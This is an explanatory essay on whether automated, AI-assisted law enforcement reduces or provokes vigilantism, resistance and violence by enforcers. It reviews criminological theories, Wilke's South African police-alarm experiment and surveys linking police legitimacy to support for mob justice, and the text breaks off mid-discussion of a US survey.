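# Does AI Enforcement Reduce or Provoke Extra-Legal Violence?

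## Three kinds of extra-legal violence and three theories of enforcement

Extra-legal violence is force used outside the law, such as a crowd beating a suspected thief to death or a police unit shooting him without a trial. States have usually tried to reduce it by enforcing their laws more completely, with more patrols, courts and prisons. Cameras, facial recognition and other AI systems now make parts of that work cheaper. If a state could detect and punish nearly every offence, private individuals might stop using force themselves, or they might turn it against the state.

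The same AI enforcement system can reduce one kind of extra-legal violence and provoke another. If a camera identifies a burglar, his neighbours may have no reason to hunt for him. But a driver fined for speeding may smash the camera, and whoever controls the network can use it to find critics as well as burglars. A single total for violence would hide most of these differences. Nobody has measured how a fully automated police force affects private violence, so the evidence comes from narrower cases, most of which cover one kind of violence and one kind of enforcement.

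### Vigilantes, resisters and lawless enforcers

Vigilantism is the punishment of suspected wrongdoers by private people without legal authority. *Delegated Revenge* (Bilz 2007) recounts a 1993 American case in which a mother named Nessler, on her way to the witness stand, pulled out a handgun and killed the man who had abused her child. The state had already found him and brought him to court, so she was not responding to a failure of detection.

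Scholars define vigilantism differently. Bateson (2021), in *The Politics of Vigilantism*, includes preventing and investigating offences as well as punishing them, so her definition covers night patrols that demand identity papers from pedestrians. MacDonald (2026) objects that this leaves open what counts as a wrong, and compares an older definition by Dumsday. Dumsday requires organised violence or threats by people who do not willingly answer to the state and who believe they are serving justice or the community. A lone shooter in a courtroom might not count as organised. Tuesta (2025), in *Is vigilantism an "extralegal" phenomenon?*, argues that the word "extralegal" itself brings in problematic normative assumptions. Punishment matters most for a question about violence, and the narrow definition covers only punishment.

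Resistance to enforcement is unlawful force against the people or equipment that enforce the law, such as the murder of a police officer or the attacks on Flock licence plate cameras in the United States. Tilly, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, includes damage to objects even in his narrow definition of violence. If such damage were left out, resistance would seem to disappear as machines replaced officers. But smashing a camera is far less serious than killing an officer, and any count that adds them together will mislead.

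Another kind of extra-legal violence is unlawful force by those who control enforcement, or by private groups they tolerate. In *Proud to Punish*, Favarel-Garrigues and Gayer describe death squads and "punishers in uniform", and name Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, among the leaders who made extrajudicial violence a way of governing. Such violence is easier to overlook when it is delegated. Rebecca Tapscott gives the example of local governments in China that employ "thugs" to enforce unpopular policies while evading responsibility for their actions. Tilly compared governments with racketeers because governments are often the largest current threat to their own citizens' livelihoods.

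Official tolerance separates this from vigilantism, but it can be hard to observe. Favarel-Garrigues and Gayer note that vigilantes rely on the authorities' inadequacy or complicity to escape prosecution. A lynching is vigilantism if the police could not reach it in time, but it belongs with the violence of the enforcers if they stood and watched. Better equipment helps when the authorities are inadequate, but not when they are complicit.

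### What "concentrating enforcement in AI" changes

Automated enforcement means that machines detect, decide or punish with little human involvement. *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, 2013) divides it into surveillance, analysis and enforcement, any of which a state can automate while leaving the rest to people. Discussions of "concentrating enforcement in AI" tend to conflate three changes: wider detection, fewer people involved in each decision, and fewer people in command.

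Wider detection raises what the political scientist James C. Scott calls legibility, meaning how easily the state can identify and locate a person or household. *Scott's social imagination* (2010) quotes him as saying that the idea came from trying to explain the long-running tension between the mobile hill peoples of Southeast Asia and the rice-growing kingdoms in the valleys. In *Seeing Like a State* he describes the premodern state as "partially blind", with little knowledge of its subjects' wealth, location or even identity, so its interventions were often crude and self-defeating. Legibility is only one part of state capacity, the state's practical ability to find offenders, reach places and carry out its decisions, so a government with cameras on every corner but no officers to send still has little capacity.

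Watching everyone also multiplies false positives, which are innocent people or acts that a system flags as offences or threats. Suppose a system scans a million innocent people a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. That is a very good error rate, but it still produces 100 false suspects a day.

Removing humans from the decision is a separate step. A camera can send its pictures to an officer, who may excuse a driver who was rushing to a hospital, or it can issue the fine itself. The editors' introduction *Law, liberty and technology* (2019) describes a criminal justice system that is moving towards decisions made without humans, with public functions passing into private hands as it does.

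Centralised control means that a few people command an enforcement system, wherever its sensors and machines are. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) argued that to maintain organised domination, rulers need an obedient staff and control of the material goods that physical force requires. In his account, the modern state brings the means of political organisation together "under a single head". When no one else can check that head any longer, the result is power concentration, the gathering of political, economic or coercive power in so few hands that others cannot restrain it.

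These changes need not arrive together. A national police force under one minister has central command but may not automate any decisions, while a town council can run its own speed camera that fines drivers automatically. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that local camera databases in the United States will merge into a national one unless statutes prevent it, which would change who can search the records even if no cameras were added. Control would still not be fully centralised, because thousands of officers might be able to see drivers' travel histories. Cato cites prosecutions of officers who used such databases to stalk former partners.

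### Enforcement as a substitute for private force

Two forms of enforcement are substitutes if more of one reduces the other, and complements if more of one increases the other. The most familiar theory treats state and private enforcement as substitutes. It usually starts from Weber's definition of the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. Strictly, this is only a definition, so we can't infer from it what happens to lynch mobs when the state hires more police.

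The sociologist Donald Black supplies a mechanism in *Crime as Social Control* (1983), which uses "self-help" to mean expressing a grievance through unilateral aggression, such as personal violence or the destruction of property. Black argues that much of what modern societies classify as crime is still self-help, in which the offender is punishing someone for a wrong, although law is commonly believed to have displaced self-help in the Western world during the Middle Ages. It seems to follow that if the law takes over the grievance, the violence loses its purpose. Cooney's *The Informal Social Control of Homicide* restates the thesis more generally, saying that legal and informal sanctions tend to vary inversely, but cautions that people can resort to self-help even where law exists. Bilz stresses that victims have to be willing to hand their revenge over to the law, and Nessler was unwilling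 to do so.

Deterrence is a second way enforcement could reduce extra-legal violence. It works by making would-be attackers fear punishment, whereas replacement addresses the victim's grievance. *Gang Behavior, Law Enforcement, and Community Values* (Akerlof and Yellen, 2016) summarises and then criticises the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which offenders respond to incentives that the government sets through its spending on police and its choice of penalties. In the simplest version, a person offends when the gain is larger than *p* × *f*, where *p* is the chance of capture and *f* is the severity of the penalty. Raising *p* from one in ten to one in two makes the expected penalty five times as large, with no change in sentencing. Vigilantes are offenders too, and widespread detection would remove the impunity they rely on.

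So vigilantism should fall by both routes, and an experiment with police alarms in South Africa bears directly on that prediction. Resistance to enforcement is a harder case for the theory. A driver who smashes the camera that fined him fits Black's definition of self-help rather well, but more enforcement cannot settle a complaint about enforcement, so only fear of capture is left to restrain him.

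The theory explains little about unlawful force by enforcers, because the people in command largely determine their own chance of being caught. *From Warre to Tyranny* (1997) disputes the view of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes and his followers that the state reduces violence. It argues that lethal conflict follows a U-shaped curve, high where state authority is absent and high again where it is extremely strong or centralised. The argument covers war and executions as well as homicide and rebellion, so some of the killing under very strong states may be legal.

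The monopoly view has other critics. Tapscott observes that many states tolerate or work with violent groups and do not seem weaker for it. Bateson notes that contributors to a collection of case studies on racist and xenophobic vigilante groups, mostly in Europe and North America, dispute the idea that vigilantism belongs to weak or failing states. If a group patrols against foreigners because they are foreigners, better policing of burglary does not obviously remove its reason to patrol.

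### Enforcement that people accept

The psychologist Tom Tyler, with Goff and MacCoun, argues in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (2015) that procedural justice produces legitimacy, and that legitimacy leads people to obey the law and cooperate with those who enforce it. Procedural justice is fair treatment in how decisions are made, which means people are heard, respected and given reasons. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun also include neutral decisions and trust in the good intentions of the police. Legitimacy is the belief among the governed that an authority has the right to rule and be obeyed.

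Tyler and colleagues rest part of their case on limited resources. Deterrence needs a credible risk of capture, and the police cannot watch enough people in enough places for long enough to maintain one. Where punishment is likely to be swift and certain, they call deterrence a viable strategy. This is a large concession when machines can do the watching, because cheap surveillance directly addresses the shortage they describe. But buying more surveillance would not necessarily produce order. Deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, the subject of *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), so sensors they don't know about will not deter them.

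Cheap cameras weaken the rest of their case less. People who regard the police as legitimate report crimes, identify suspects and serve as witnesses and jurors. They may also support the authorities in a crisis, when the authorities are least able to reward or threaten anyone.

Robinson and Holcomb connect the argument to vigilantism. When a community sees the criminal law regularly doing injustice, or failing to do justice, people become less willing to defer to it, and seeing it fail to do justice can provoke them to act for themselves. But a suspect and the people who want him punished may have different ideas of what is fair. Favarel-Garrigues and Gayer describe all kinds of vigilantes as resenting delays, quibbling and the rights of the accused. Listening patiently to a defendant serves procedural justice, but it may also enrage his accusers.

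On this theory, enforcement reduces vigilantism only where people accept the enforcer, and resistance depends on how enforcement treats them. Removing humans from the decision could make people more or less willing to accept enforcement. A machine may be more neutral than a tired officer but much worse at considering an excuse or giving a reason. Legitimacy also does not prevent violence by the enforcers themselves. Tyler and colleagues acknowledge that people who feel obliged to obey will sometimes follow legitimate directives to harm others.

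The conditional theory and the simpler one can both be true. *Vigilante Justice Violence in Ghana* (Ampomah, 2025) takes a hypothesis from each. The first is that visible police directly reduce support for instant justice, as Black's account implies, and the second is that procedural justice reduces it through legitimacy.

### Enforcement as provocation

Others expect enforcement to create some of the violence it is meant to suppress. In *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993), the criminologist Lawrence Sherman calls this defiance. He argues that a punishment will increase crime when the offender sees it as unfair and as stigmatizing him rather than his act, has weak ties to the punisher or the community behind it, and refuses to acknowledge his shame. He applies this to groups as well as individuals. He also allows that a sanction can make the wider community more compliant even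 if the people punished become less so, which means a state might face fewer but angrier offenders. Braithwaite (2018) also argues that punishment, or just the threat of it, can provoke defiance that makes crime more likely, though he still supports using deterrence after other methods have failed.

Sherman and Tyler both care about fairness. Tyler expects unfairness mainly to make people less likely to obey or help the state, while Sherman expects that it can lead to new offences.

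Another version of the theory does not depend on anger. Akerlof and Yellen fault Becker for assuming that police detect crime in proportion to what they spend on monitoring. They argue that police rely heavily on tips from residents, and that street gangs know this. A gang therefore keeps residents quiet, partly through fear and partly by limiting its own violence, keeping rival gangs out and punishing members who go too far. Harsher policing can backfire if it leads residents to see the police as just another hostile gang and stop giving tips.

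*Gang Rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2021) models a similar idea as imperfect competition between a gang and the state, which both supply order to the same residents. In the standard version, when the state supplies more, the gang's best response is to supply less. The paper then adds that governing also protects the gang's drug income, because residents of orderly streets have less need to call the police and loyal residents are less likely to inform. A stronger state presence threatens that income, which makes loyalty more valuable to the gang, so the gang may respond by governing more, making state and gang rule complements. The effect should be larger where the gang has more illicit income to protect, and where the state's presence brings economic development, since more business means more disputes to settle. Gang governance includes punishing thieves, which makes it a form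 of vigilantism even when residents welcome it.

Both accounts assume that police need residents to talk. A dense network of sensors would make Becker's assumption more realistic, and a gang would then gain less from its neighbours' silence. It might stop punishing thieves on their behalf, and it might also stop sparing the neighbours themselves.

| Theory | Vigilantism | Resistance to enforcement | Unlawful force by enforcers or groups they tolerate |
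|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement and deterrence (Weber, Black, Becker) | Falls as enforcement widens | Falls if attackers expect capture; the grievance remains | No clear prediction; depends on who can punish the enforcers |
| Legitimacy (Tyler) | Falls where people accept the enforcer | Falls with fair treatment, rises with unfair treatment | Fair procedure restrains it, but habits of obedience can assist it |
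| Provocation (Sherman, Akerlof and Yellen, Blattman and colleagues) | Can rise, especially where armed groups have income to protect | Rises among people who feel wronged and have weak ties to the state | No direct prediction; defiance may give rulers a pretext for it |

A fall in mob violence after the police arrive would fit both the first two rows. To tell them apart, a researcher would also need to know whether residents trusted the police beforehand, and whether violence fell less among those who did not.

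## South Africa: police alarms and willingness to join a mob

The most direct evidence on whether people give up vigilantism when police can find them comes from a single police precinct in South Africa. For the working paper *How Does the State Replace the Community?* (2023), the political scientist Anna Wilke randomly assigned some households an alarm that put their names and location on file with the police, and later asked residents whether they would join a mob. Mob violence kills an average of two people a day in South Africa, according to *How the State Discourages Vigilantism*, Wilke's 2025 summary of the study's later version in the *American Journal of Political Science*. The summary describes the same design and conclusions as the working paper, which has the detailed figures.

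### The township and the alarm

The precinct is a poor, mostly black township in North West Province. The apartheid state laid out townships so that police could control them easily, but informal settlements have since made many of them hard to navigate. Few streets in this township have names, and its houses are numbered under three systems, sometimes out of sequence even within one system. Among respondents without an alarm, 55% thought police would take more than two hours to come to an emergency or would never come.

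Many households own a whistle to summon the neighbours instead. Neighbours who catch a suspected burglar may beat him badly or kill him. In most parts of the precinct, at least a quarter of respondents remembered a mob attack from a single three-month period in 2018. Police sometimes arrest the attackers, though residents also tell many stories of officers ignoring the attacks. Officers often told Wilke that a major difficulty in investigating these cases was an "anonymous crowd" whose members would not testify.

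A South African non-profit organisation developed the alarm with the police. When a resident presses the panic button, officers at the local station receive text messages with the owner's name, phone number and nearby landmarks. The station also keeps these details on file, and the police logo on the console reminds the household daily of its link to the police. The alarm makes the household "legible" to the police, in Scott's sense. Because the precinct has only 100 of these alarms among more than 42,000 residents, many officers could find the homes from memory.

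Wilke selected 250 households, 135 from a police list of vulnerable homes and 115 from high-crime areas. She sorted them into 50 groups of five, matched by location and by their views on vigilantism, and randomly chose two households in each group to receive an alarm. By the first survey, 93 of these 100 households had an alarm. She still compared all 100 with the other 150, because leaving out households that refused or missed out on an alarm could have skewed the comparison. Interviewers visited one month after the alarms were installed and again after eight months.

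### What residents said they would do

Asking people whether they had taken part in a beating could have incriminated them, so Wilke asked about a hypothetical one. In the scenario, some men from the community have caught the burglar who stole from the respondent, and they want to beat him up. Respondents scored 0 if they would calm the group and wait for the police, 0.5 if they would let the beating go on without joining, and 1 if they would join. In the eight-month survey, Wilke also asked about joining a crowd that was already beating a thief, and averaged the two answers. He measured reliance on police, also from 0 to 1, by combining questions about alerting police to a break-in and reporting other crimes.

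| Outcome | Average without alarm | Change with alarm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on police, one month | 0.60 | +0.097 | below 0.001 |
| Reliance on police, eight months | 0.64 | +0.075 | 0.003 |
| Willingness to join a mob, one month | 0.24 | −0.078 | 0.006 |
| Willingness to join a mob, eight months | 0.17 | −0.012 | 0.344 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large in the direction Wilke predicted. These one-sided tests are easier to pass than tests that allow for a change in either direction.

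The fall of 0.078 after one month is about a third of the average without an alarm. Roughly eight people in 100 might have moved from joining the beating to calming the crowd, or 16 by one step, for example from standing by to calming the crowd. The fall therefore doesn't mean that 7.8% of people changed their minds.

After eight months, the average effect on mob violence had almost disappeared. Part of the decline comes from the added question, where people with alarms were very slightly more willing to join a mob than people without them. On the original question, people with alarms were still less willing by 0.039, but this difference is half the earlier effect and could easily be due to chance. People without alarms also became less supportive of vigilantism over time. Wilke suggests that they may have heard about the project, which would make her estimates too low.

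Alarm owners' stated reliance on police lasted better, but they were no more likely than others to have spoken to the police. Wilke suggests this is because the alarms deterred burglars, so owners had less to report, but she found little evidence that owners suffered fewer crimes.

### Who changed

Before the alarms were installed, Wilke asked one woman in each household whether police would be likely to hear about a mob attack and arrest the attackers. A little under half thought it unlikely. Among their households, willingness to join a mob was still 0.100 lower after eight months in those with an alarm than in those without one (p = 0.011).

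To compare them with the households that had expected arrests, Wilke used an interaction term, which measures how far the effect of the alarm differs between groups. In simplified form, the regression is:

willingness = *a* + *b* × alarm + *c* × expected arrests + *d* × (alarm × expected arrests)

Both "alarm" and "expected arrests" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a household that had not expected arrests, the last two terms are zero and the alarm's effect is *b*, which is −0.100. For a household that had expected them, the effect is *b* + *d*. Wilke estimates *d* at 0.158, so the sum is +0.058. Willingness to join a mob therefore did not fall among people who already expected arrests. It may have risen slightly, though a rise of that size could be chance. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the average for the whole sample is close to zero.

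The fall in willingness among the pessimists shrinks to 0.069 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.114) when Wilke adjusts for other household characteristics. The difference between pessimists and optimists remains significant after the same adjustment, at 0.127 (p = 0.018). The evidence that the alarm affected the two groups differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced the pessimists' willingness by any particular amount.

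### Better service or fear of prison

Wilke considers two explanations, which match the replacement and deterrence routes of the simpler theory. Police who can find a house quickly offer a better service, and residents may come to prefer it to a mob. But police who know a household may also recognise its members in a mob, so residents may fear prison if they join one. If fear is the reason, the state has taken away an option that many residents wanted to keep. Almost half of the respondents without alarms opposed prison even for vigilantes who had killed a suspect.

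The alarm changed both beliefs. Among households that had not expected arrests, it raised ratings of police service by 0.085, and it raised the share who thought police did everything they could to imprison vigilantes by about nine percentage points. These changes don't establish which belief mattered, but three other results suggest it was fear of punishment.

Alarm owners were as willing as other people to call their neighbours when a burglar came. Fear of prison would deter owners from beating a suspect but not from calling neighbours, which is legal. Greater trust in the police, by contrast, should also have made them less likely to call neighbours. The finding is only weak evidence for fear of prison over trust, because someone with a burglar at the door may want everybody to come, however much they trust the police.

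Wilke's separate information experiment is better evidence. During the eight-month survey, 815 people, including neighbours of the original households, were randomly assigned to hear an interviewer read one, both or neither of two local news articles. One article reported that two rapists had together received 13 life sentences plus 240 years in prison. The other reported that police were investigating more than 40 cases of vigilantism and had arrested several suspects.

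Neither article changed beliefs about the police across the whole sample. Wilke therefore looked, as she had planned, at people with low expectations, including 244 who thought police cared little about sending vigilantes to prison. Among them, the article about the rapists raised the share who believed police worked hard to punish criminals by 12 percentage points, from 23%, but had no effect on willingness to join a mob. The article about vigilantism made them more likely to expect vigilantes to go to prison and reduced their willingness to join a mob by 0.083, from 0.43 (p = 0.044).

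This is fairly good evidence that fear of prison can discourage vigilantism. It is weaker evidence against the service explanation, because the alarm was meant to bring a quick response to burglary, whereas the article described long sentences for rape. A resident might be impressed by the sentences and still expect nobody to come when a burglar breaks in. An article about police reaching burglaries within minutes would have tested the service explanation more closely.

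Wilke also tested whether the articles changed the alarm's effect. If people worry about being recognised in a mob, the alarm should deter them most when they have just heard that police prosecute mobs. The results roughly fit this prediction. Among people who did not hear the article about the rapists, the alarm's effect on willingness was 0.169 lower for those who heard the article about vigilantism than for those who heard neither (p = 0.043). The alarm had no detectable effect on people who heard neither article, and the article about the rapists did not strengthen its effect. The 0.169 estimate comes from 211 people and a comparison Wilke had not planned in advance. Her planned comparison showed a smaller difference of 0.097 (p = 0.076).

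This result is in some tension with the earlier split between pessimists and optimists. If being identifiable frightens only people who expect prosecution, the alarm should have had the most effect on those who expected arrests from the start, but they were the ones who did not change. Wilke's first analysis plan specified a test in that direction. She reversed it in a second plan, registered after the one-month survey and before the eight-month one.

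The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that the alarm changed what pessimists believed about the police. Their confidence that police were motivated to do their jobs rose sharply, while the optimists had less to learn. Both groups became more likely to think that police knew their household, by almost exactly the same amount. Being known to the police was therefore not enough to deter people; they also had to come to believe that the police would act on what they knew.

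Facial recognition could make a crowd far less anonymous than a list of 100 addresses could, and police would depend less on witnesses. But residents who have watched officers ignore mob attacks for years may reasonably assume that officers will ignore the footage too.

Better service may also fail to win people over because they dislike what the courts do with suspects, which faster arrests would not change. More than half of South Africans are dissatisfied with the courts, and their most common complaint is that sentences are too lenient. Some alarm owners asked for the siren to be placed out of sight, which suggests they wanted more than to scare off burglars. Wilke interprets this as a wish to get help from the police while letting thieves go on fearing the neighbours.

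### Limits of the experiment

The main weakness is that nobody observed any violence. People who tell an interviewer that they would calm a crowd may behave differently when the crowd has caught the man who robbed them. Alarm owners might also have learned to give answers that would please the police. To check for this, Wilke asked about mob attacks that had happened before the alarms were installed. Alarm owners reported at least as many as other people did, so they had not become reluctant to discuss the subject. But it is easier to admit seeing a beating than to admit that you would join one, so the check doesn't fully rule out that alarm owners hid their willingness to take part.

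About 64% of respondents in the eight-month survey were also women, while the people who carry out the beatings are often men. This could affect the results, because in surveys of more than 13,000 people in Uganda, Tanzania and South Africa, Wilke found that women supported mob vigilantism more than men did. Men had more reason to worry that a mob would falsely accuse them.

Every household in the experiment had agreed in advance to have an alarm. Of the 358 households in the original survey, 31 turned one down at some point. They were more willing than the rest to take part in vigilantism (16% against 11%) and less confident that police would come when called. Wilke argues that leaving out households with little confidence in the police probably made the alarm look less effective than it is, since such households responded to it most. That may be right for a voluntary alarm, but a network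 of street cameras would also cover people who would have refused, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would be deterred or would resent the cameras and attack them.

It is also unclear whether the effect would hold on a larger scale. Wilke doubts that police could know or attend to every home if every home had an alarm. Even with so few alarms, some officers complained of too much demand. Residents set them off 159 times in about seven and a half months, though only 15 of the households reported a crime in roughly the last six. Some calls were for other emergencies, such as a fire next door, and some were accidents. One woman was surprised to find police at her door after her child pressed the button. Software might filter out some of these calls, but someone would still have to respond to the rest in person.

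### Experiments elsewhere

Other experiments also find that people turn towards the state when it works better, but they don't all suggest that fear is the reason. In *Trust in State and Nonstate Actors*, Acemoglu, Cheema and colleagues (2020) truthfully told villagers in rural Pakistan that a new policy had cut the backlog of court cases in a nearby district by 20% and had now reached their own. The villagers then played games with real money in which they could support either the state courts or panchayats, informal councils of village elders. They gave about 15% more to the courts than before and about 10% less to the councils. The information was about delays and didn't threaten people who used a council, so better service seems to have drawn villagers away from the councils. But panchayats mostly mediate and impose penalties, and only sometimes resort to physical retaliation, so they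 are a poor stand-in for a mob.

In rural Liberia, people became more willing to report crime to the police without trusting them more. *Establishing the Rule of Law in Weak and War-torn States* (Blair, Karim and Morse, 2019) examined regular visits by newly retrained police officers, who held town meetings, patrolled on foot and played football with local youths. Of 74 communities, 36 received the visits. According to *Brief 76*, Kuipers's summary of the trial, residents there became 16 percentage points more likely to report a serious crime. They did not trust the police more than other people did, nor were they more likely to say they would choose the police over informal bodies. The extra reporting came almost entirely from people who fared badly under customary justice. This supports Wilke's broader argument that people may cooperate with the state without being satisfied with it, though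 these residents seem to have been motivated by the lack of a good alternative rather than fear of prison.

A later trial in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, provides better evidence on mob violence itself than Wilke's. In *Strengthening the Rule of Law Through Community Policing*, Morse (2025) worked with the police in 93 communities, 45 of which took part in a ten-month programme of meetings, foot patrols and support for local watch groups. Mob violence was roughly 40% lower in those 45. Residents also thought better of the police and became less willing to condone mob violence, but overall crime did not fall, and people did not report more crimes or feel safer.

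Police presence on the streets probably had little to do with the fall. EGAP's *Building Trust and Improving Effectiveness*, a research network's case study of the same trial, reports that only 13% of residents in the chosen communities had seen a foot patrol, while attendance at police meetings rose by 30 percentage points. If the meetings and the watch groups produced the fall, it came from the part of policing that is hardest to automate. It is also hard to repeat. Wilke and other researchers pooled six community policing trials from the Global South and found that the programmes had largely failed to improve relations between citizens and police and had not reduced crime.

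In Bougainville, a region of Papua New Guinea, stationing police in villages increased support for an informal authority. Cooper (2018), in *State Capacity and Gender Inequality*, randomly assigned permanent officers to 17 remote villages and compared them with 22 others. He expected women to bring the police complaints they would once have kept to themselves, and accused men to turn to the village chief for protection. In one such case, described in a 2008 police record, officers took a man to jail for attempted rape, and the chief negotiated his release by promising a customary trial. The chief then ordered him to pay the woman about 30 US dollars, which he seems never to have paid.

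After eight months, men in the villages with police were more likely to agree that officers should never tell a chief how to settle a dispute. Both police and chiefs were more often involved in disputes between women and men, and crime did not measurably fall. State and informal authority were complements here, as Cooper had predicted, because opposing sides in a dispute wanted different authorities. The alarm experiment could not have detected a similar effect, because Wilke asked what crime victims and bystanders would do and never asked the accused.

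The law's treatment of the informal authority may explain some of the disagreement. Wilke cites Soeren Henn (2022), who found that a stronger state weakens chiefs only where they have no place in the country's legal framework. This is what one would expect if people abandon informal justice because they fear punishment, since nobody risks prison by going to a chief whom the state recognises. Mob violence is a crime everywhere in South Africa, so a stronger state should reduce it, provided that the police enforce the law against mobs. Wilke does not explain why politicians and officials would want the police to do so when so many voters support the mobs.

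## Legitimacy: support for vigilantism and trust in policing by machine

In the South African township, fear of prison seems to have turned more people away from mobs than trust in the police did. Tyler's theory gives trust a larger role, because people who regard the police as legitimate should be willing to leave suspects to them. On this theory, automation that catches more offenders could still increase vigilantism if it makes the police seem less legitimate. This would happen only if people who doubt the police are more likely to support vigilantes, and if people think less of enforcement by machines than of enforcement by officers. Surveys and experiments give some support to both claims, but the two sets of evidence mostly concern different aspects of legitimacy.

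### Distrust of the police and support for vigilantes

The broadest evidence comes from Latin America. In *Institutional Ineffectiveness, Illegitimacy, and Public Support for Vigilantism in Latin America*, Nivette (2016) used the 2012 AmericasBarometer, a regional opinion survey, to study support for lethal vigilantism in 323 provinces of 18 countries. The most robust predictors of support were believing that institutions were illegitimate, having been a victim of crime, and favoring harsh punishment. Provincial homicide rates predicted support only in certain situations. The finding about harsh punishment poses a problem for Tyler's theory, because a person who wants rapists dead may still want that however fairly the police behave.

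Cruz and Kloppe-Santamaría, in *Determinants of Support for Extralegal Violence in Latin America and the Caribbean*, analysed a survey of about 35,000 people in 23 countries. Their index of approval, from 0 to 100, covers police torture and a husband hitting an unfaithful wife as well as three kinds of killing, so it measures more than support for vigilantism. Other things being equal, people with full support for the political system scored 5.8 points lower than people with none, and victims of crime scored 3.9 points higher than non-victims. Approval varied much more between situations, averaging 53 for killing a man who had raped one's child and 28 for "social cleansing", the killing of people whom some consider undesirable.

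The number of police per head made no detectable difference, although a comparison of 23 countries could easily miss one. People who had asked the authorities for help approved of violence slightly more than those who had not, the opposite of what Cruz and Kloppe-Santamaría expected. Perhaps people mainly ask for help when they are already in trouble, or perhaps the help disappoints them.

Support for a political system is different from trust in the police, which Tankebe and Asif asked about directly in *Police Legitimacy and Support for Vigilante Violence in Pakistan*. They surveyed 510 heads of household, most of them men, in three towns within Lahore: wealthy Gulberg, Wagah on the Indian border, and Ravi, where many rural migrants live. About 49% agreed that members of the public may beat up suspects, 61% would not blame people who kill armed robbers, and 75% thought it pointless to hand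 a suspect to the police, "because they won't bring the offender to justice". The last statement is itself a judgement on the police, so part of any link between distrust and support for vigilantism is built into the measure of that support.

The table gives standardised coefficients. Each is the change in support for vigilantism, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor when the other predictors are held constant. An asterisk marks results with a p-value below 0.05.

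| View or experience of the police | All three towns | Wagah | Ravi | Gulberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness (little corruption) | −0.20* | −0.19* | −0.15* | −0.28* |
| Quality of decisions | −0.02 | 0.13 | −0.23* | 0.01 |
| Respectful treatment | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Neighbourhood security | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Responsiveness | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Felt duty to obey | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.15* | 0.05 |

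Only police lawfulness predicted support for vigilantism in every town. Tankebe and Asif measured lawfulness by asking how often people had bribed an officer, seen someone else do so, or known the police to drop a case for a relative or friend. Its coefficient of −0.20 amounts to about 0.17 points on the five-point support scale. Living in Ravi rather than Gulberg predicted support more strongly than anything people reported about the police.

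The corruption questions may also have measured more than contact with corrupt police. Someone who has often paid officers to overlook his offences is an offender himself, and Tankebe and Asif concede that they can't tell whether the corruption or his own offending made him more tolerant of vigilantes.

The felt duty to obey comes closest to legitimacy in Tyler's sense, and it mattered only in Ravi. It may not have mattered elsewhere because the average was just 1.72 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left few dutiful people to compare with the rest. In a London survey of 1,017 people that Tankebe and Asif cite, the duty to obey predicted whether people would use violence to settle disputes, but police effectiveness did not. The Ravi result could also be a fluke, since a table with 18 coefficients for separate towns should contain about one false positive at this threshold.

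Corruption might matter more than speed because it changes how people see an arrest. Tankebe and Asif draw on fieldwork in Bolivia by the anthropologist Daniel Goldstein, who describes residents assuming that police take bribes from thieves. When officers arrive to stop a lynching, the crowd thinks they have come to rescue their accomplices. Faster detection would not help here, and it might expose the officers to attack. In the Pakistani city of Sialkot, a mob killed two brothers it wrongly suspected of robbery while police officers were present.

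Results differ again in Ghana. Tankebe surveyed 374 residents of the capital, Accra, for *Self-Help, Policing, and Procedural Justice*. Age, education and the perceived trustworthiness of the police were the most significant predictors of support for vigilantism, while experience of police corruption was unrelated to support. Ampomah used a nationwide survey by Afrobarometer, an African research network, and found lower support among people with a visible police station nearby. People's belief that the police respond to calls explained part of this link, though it made no difference in Lahore. Neither visible patrols nor police legitimacy predicted support.

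A police station may matter more than a patrol because people know where to find it. But governments do not place stations at random, so neighbourhoods with one may differ in other ways. Afrobarometer also reports that Ghanaians overwhelmingly reject mob justice, so greater legitimacy has less room to reduce support for vigilantes in Ghana than in countries where that support is common.

So some kind of distrust usually goes with support for vigilantism, but the kind varies from place to place, and the relationship is often weak. An experiment in the dissertation *Taking the Law into Our Hands* comes closer to measuring behaviour. People risked real money in a game with a mock thief, and were more willing to confront him when their neighbours were likely to help and the police were unlikely to intervene. The dissertation describes such police as untrustworthy, but a player who doesn't expect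 them to come may have no opinion about their legitimacy. The result therefore fits the simpler theory, in which state and private enforcement are substitutes, at least as well as it fits Tyler's.

### Officers, algorithms and cameras

Whether automation lowers trust is a separate question, and researchers have mostly studied it in rich countries where vigilantism is rare. *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment with 642 people in the United Kingdom. It took place in November 2020, a few months after a public outcry over an algorithm that had lowered almost 40% of A-level results in England.

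Each participant read a story about either a sergeant deciding whether to search some suspicious men or an inspector deciding whether to send more officers to a crime hotspot. The officer relied on either experience or an algorithm, and the decision either succeeded or failed. In the hotspot story, people trusted the decision less when an algorithm had guided it, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. In the search story, the algorithm made no difference to trust, and people rated it as slightly fairer. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public may be more open to a machine in stop and search because people know about human bias there.

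Success raised trust whether or not the officer had used an algorithm. People who read about an algorithm also became more supportive of police algorithms in general than people who read about an officer's judgement. People may therefore dislike the technology less if it works, though reading one story is very different from living under the system. An officer carried out the decision in every version, so the experiment did not test a machine that acts alone.

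Who controls the system may matter more than what it is for. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. They randomly varied which agency was considering an AI tool (the local sheriff or the FBI), what the tool would do (predict where crime was likely to occur or look for misconduct by officers), and whether the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

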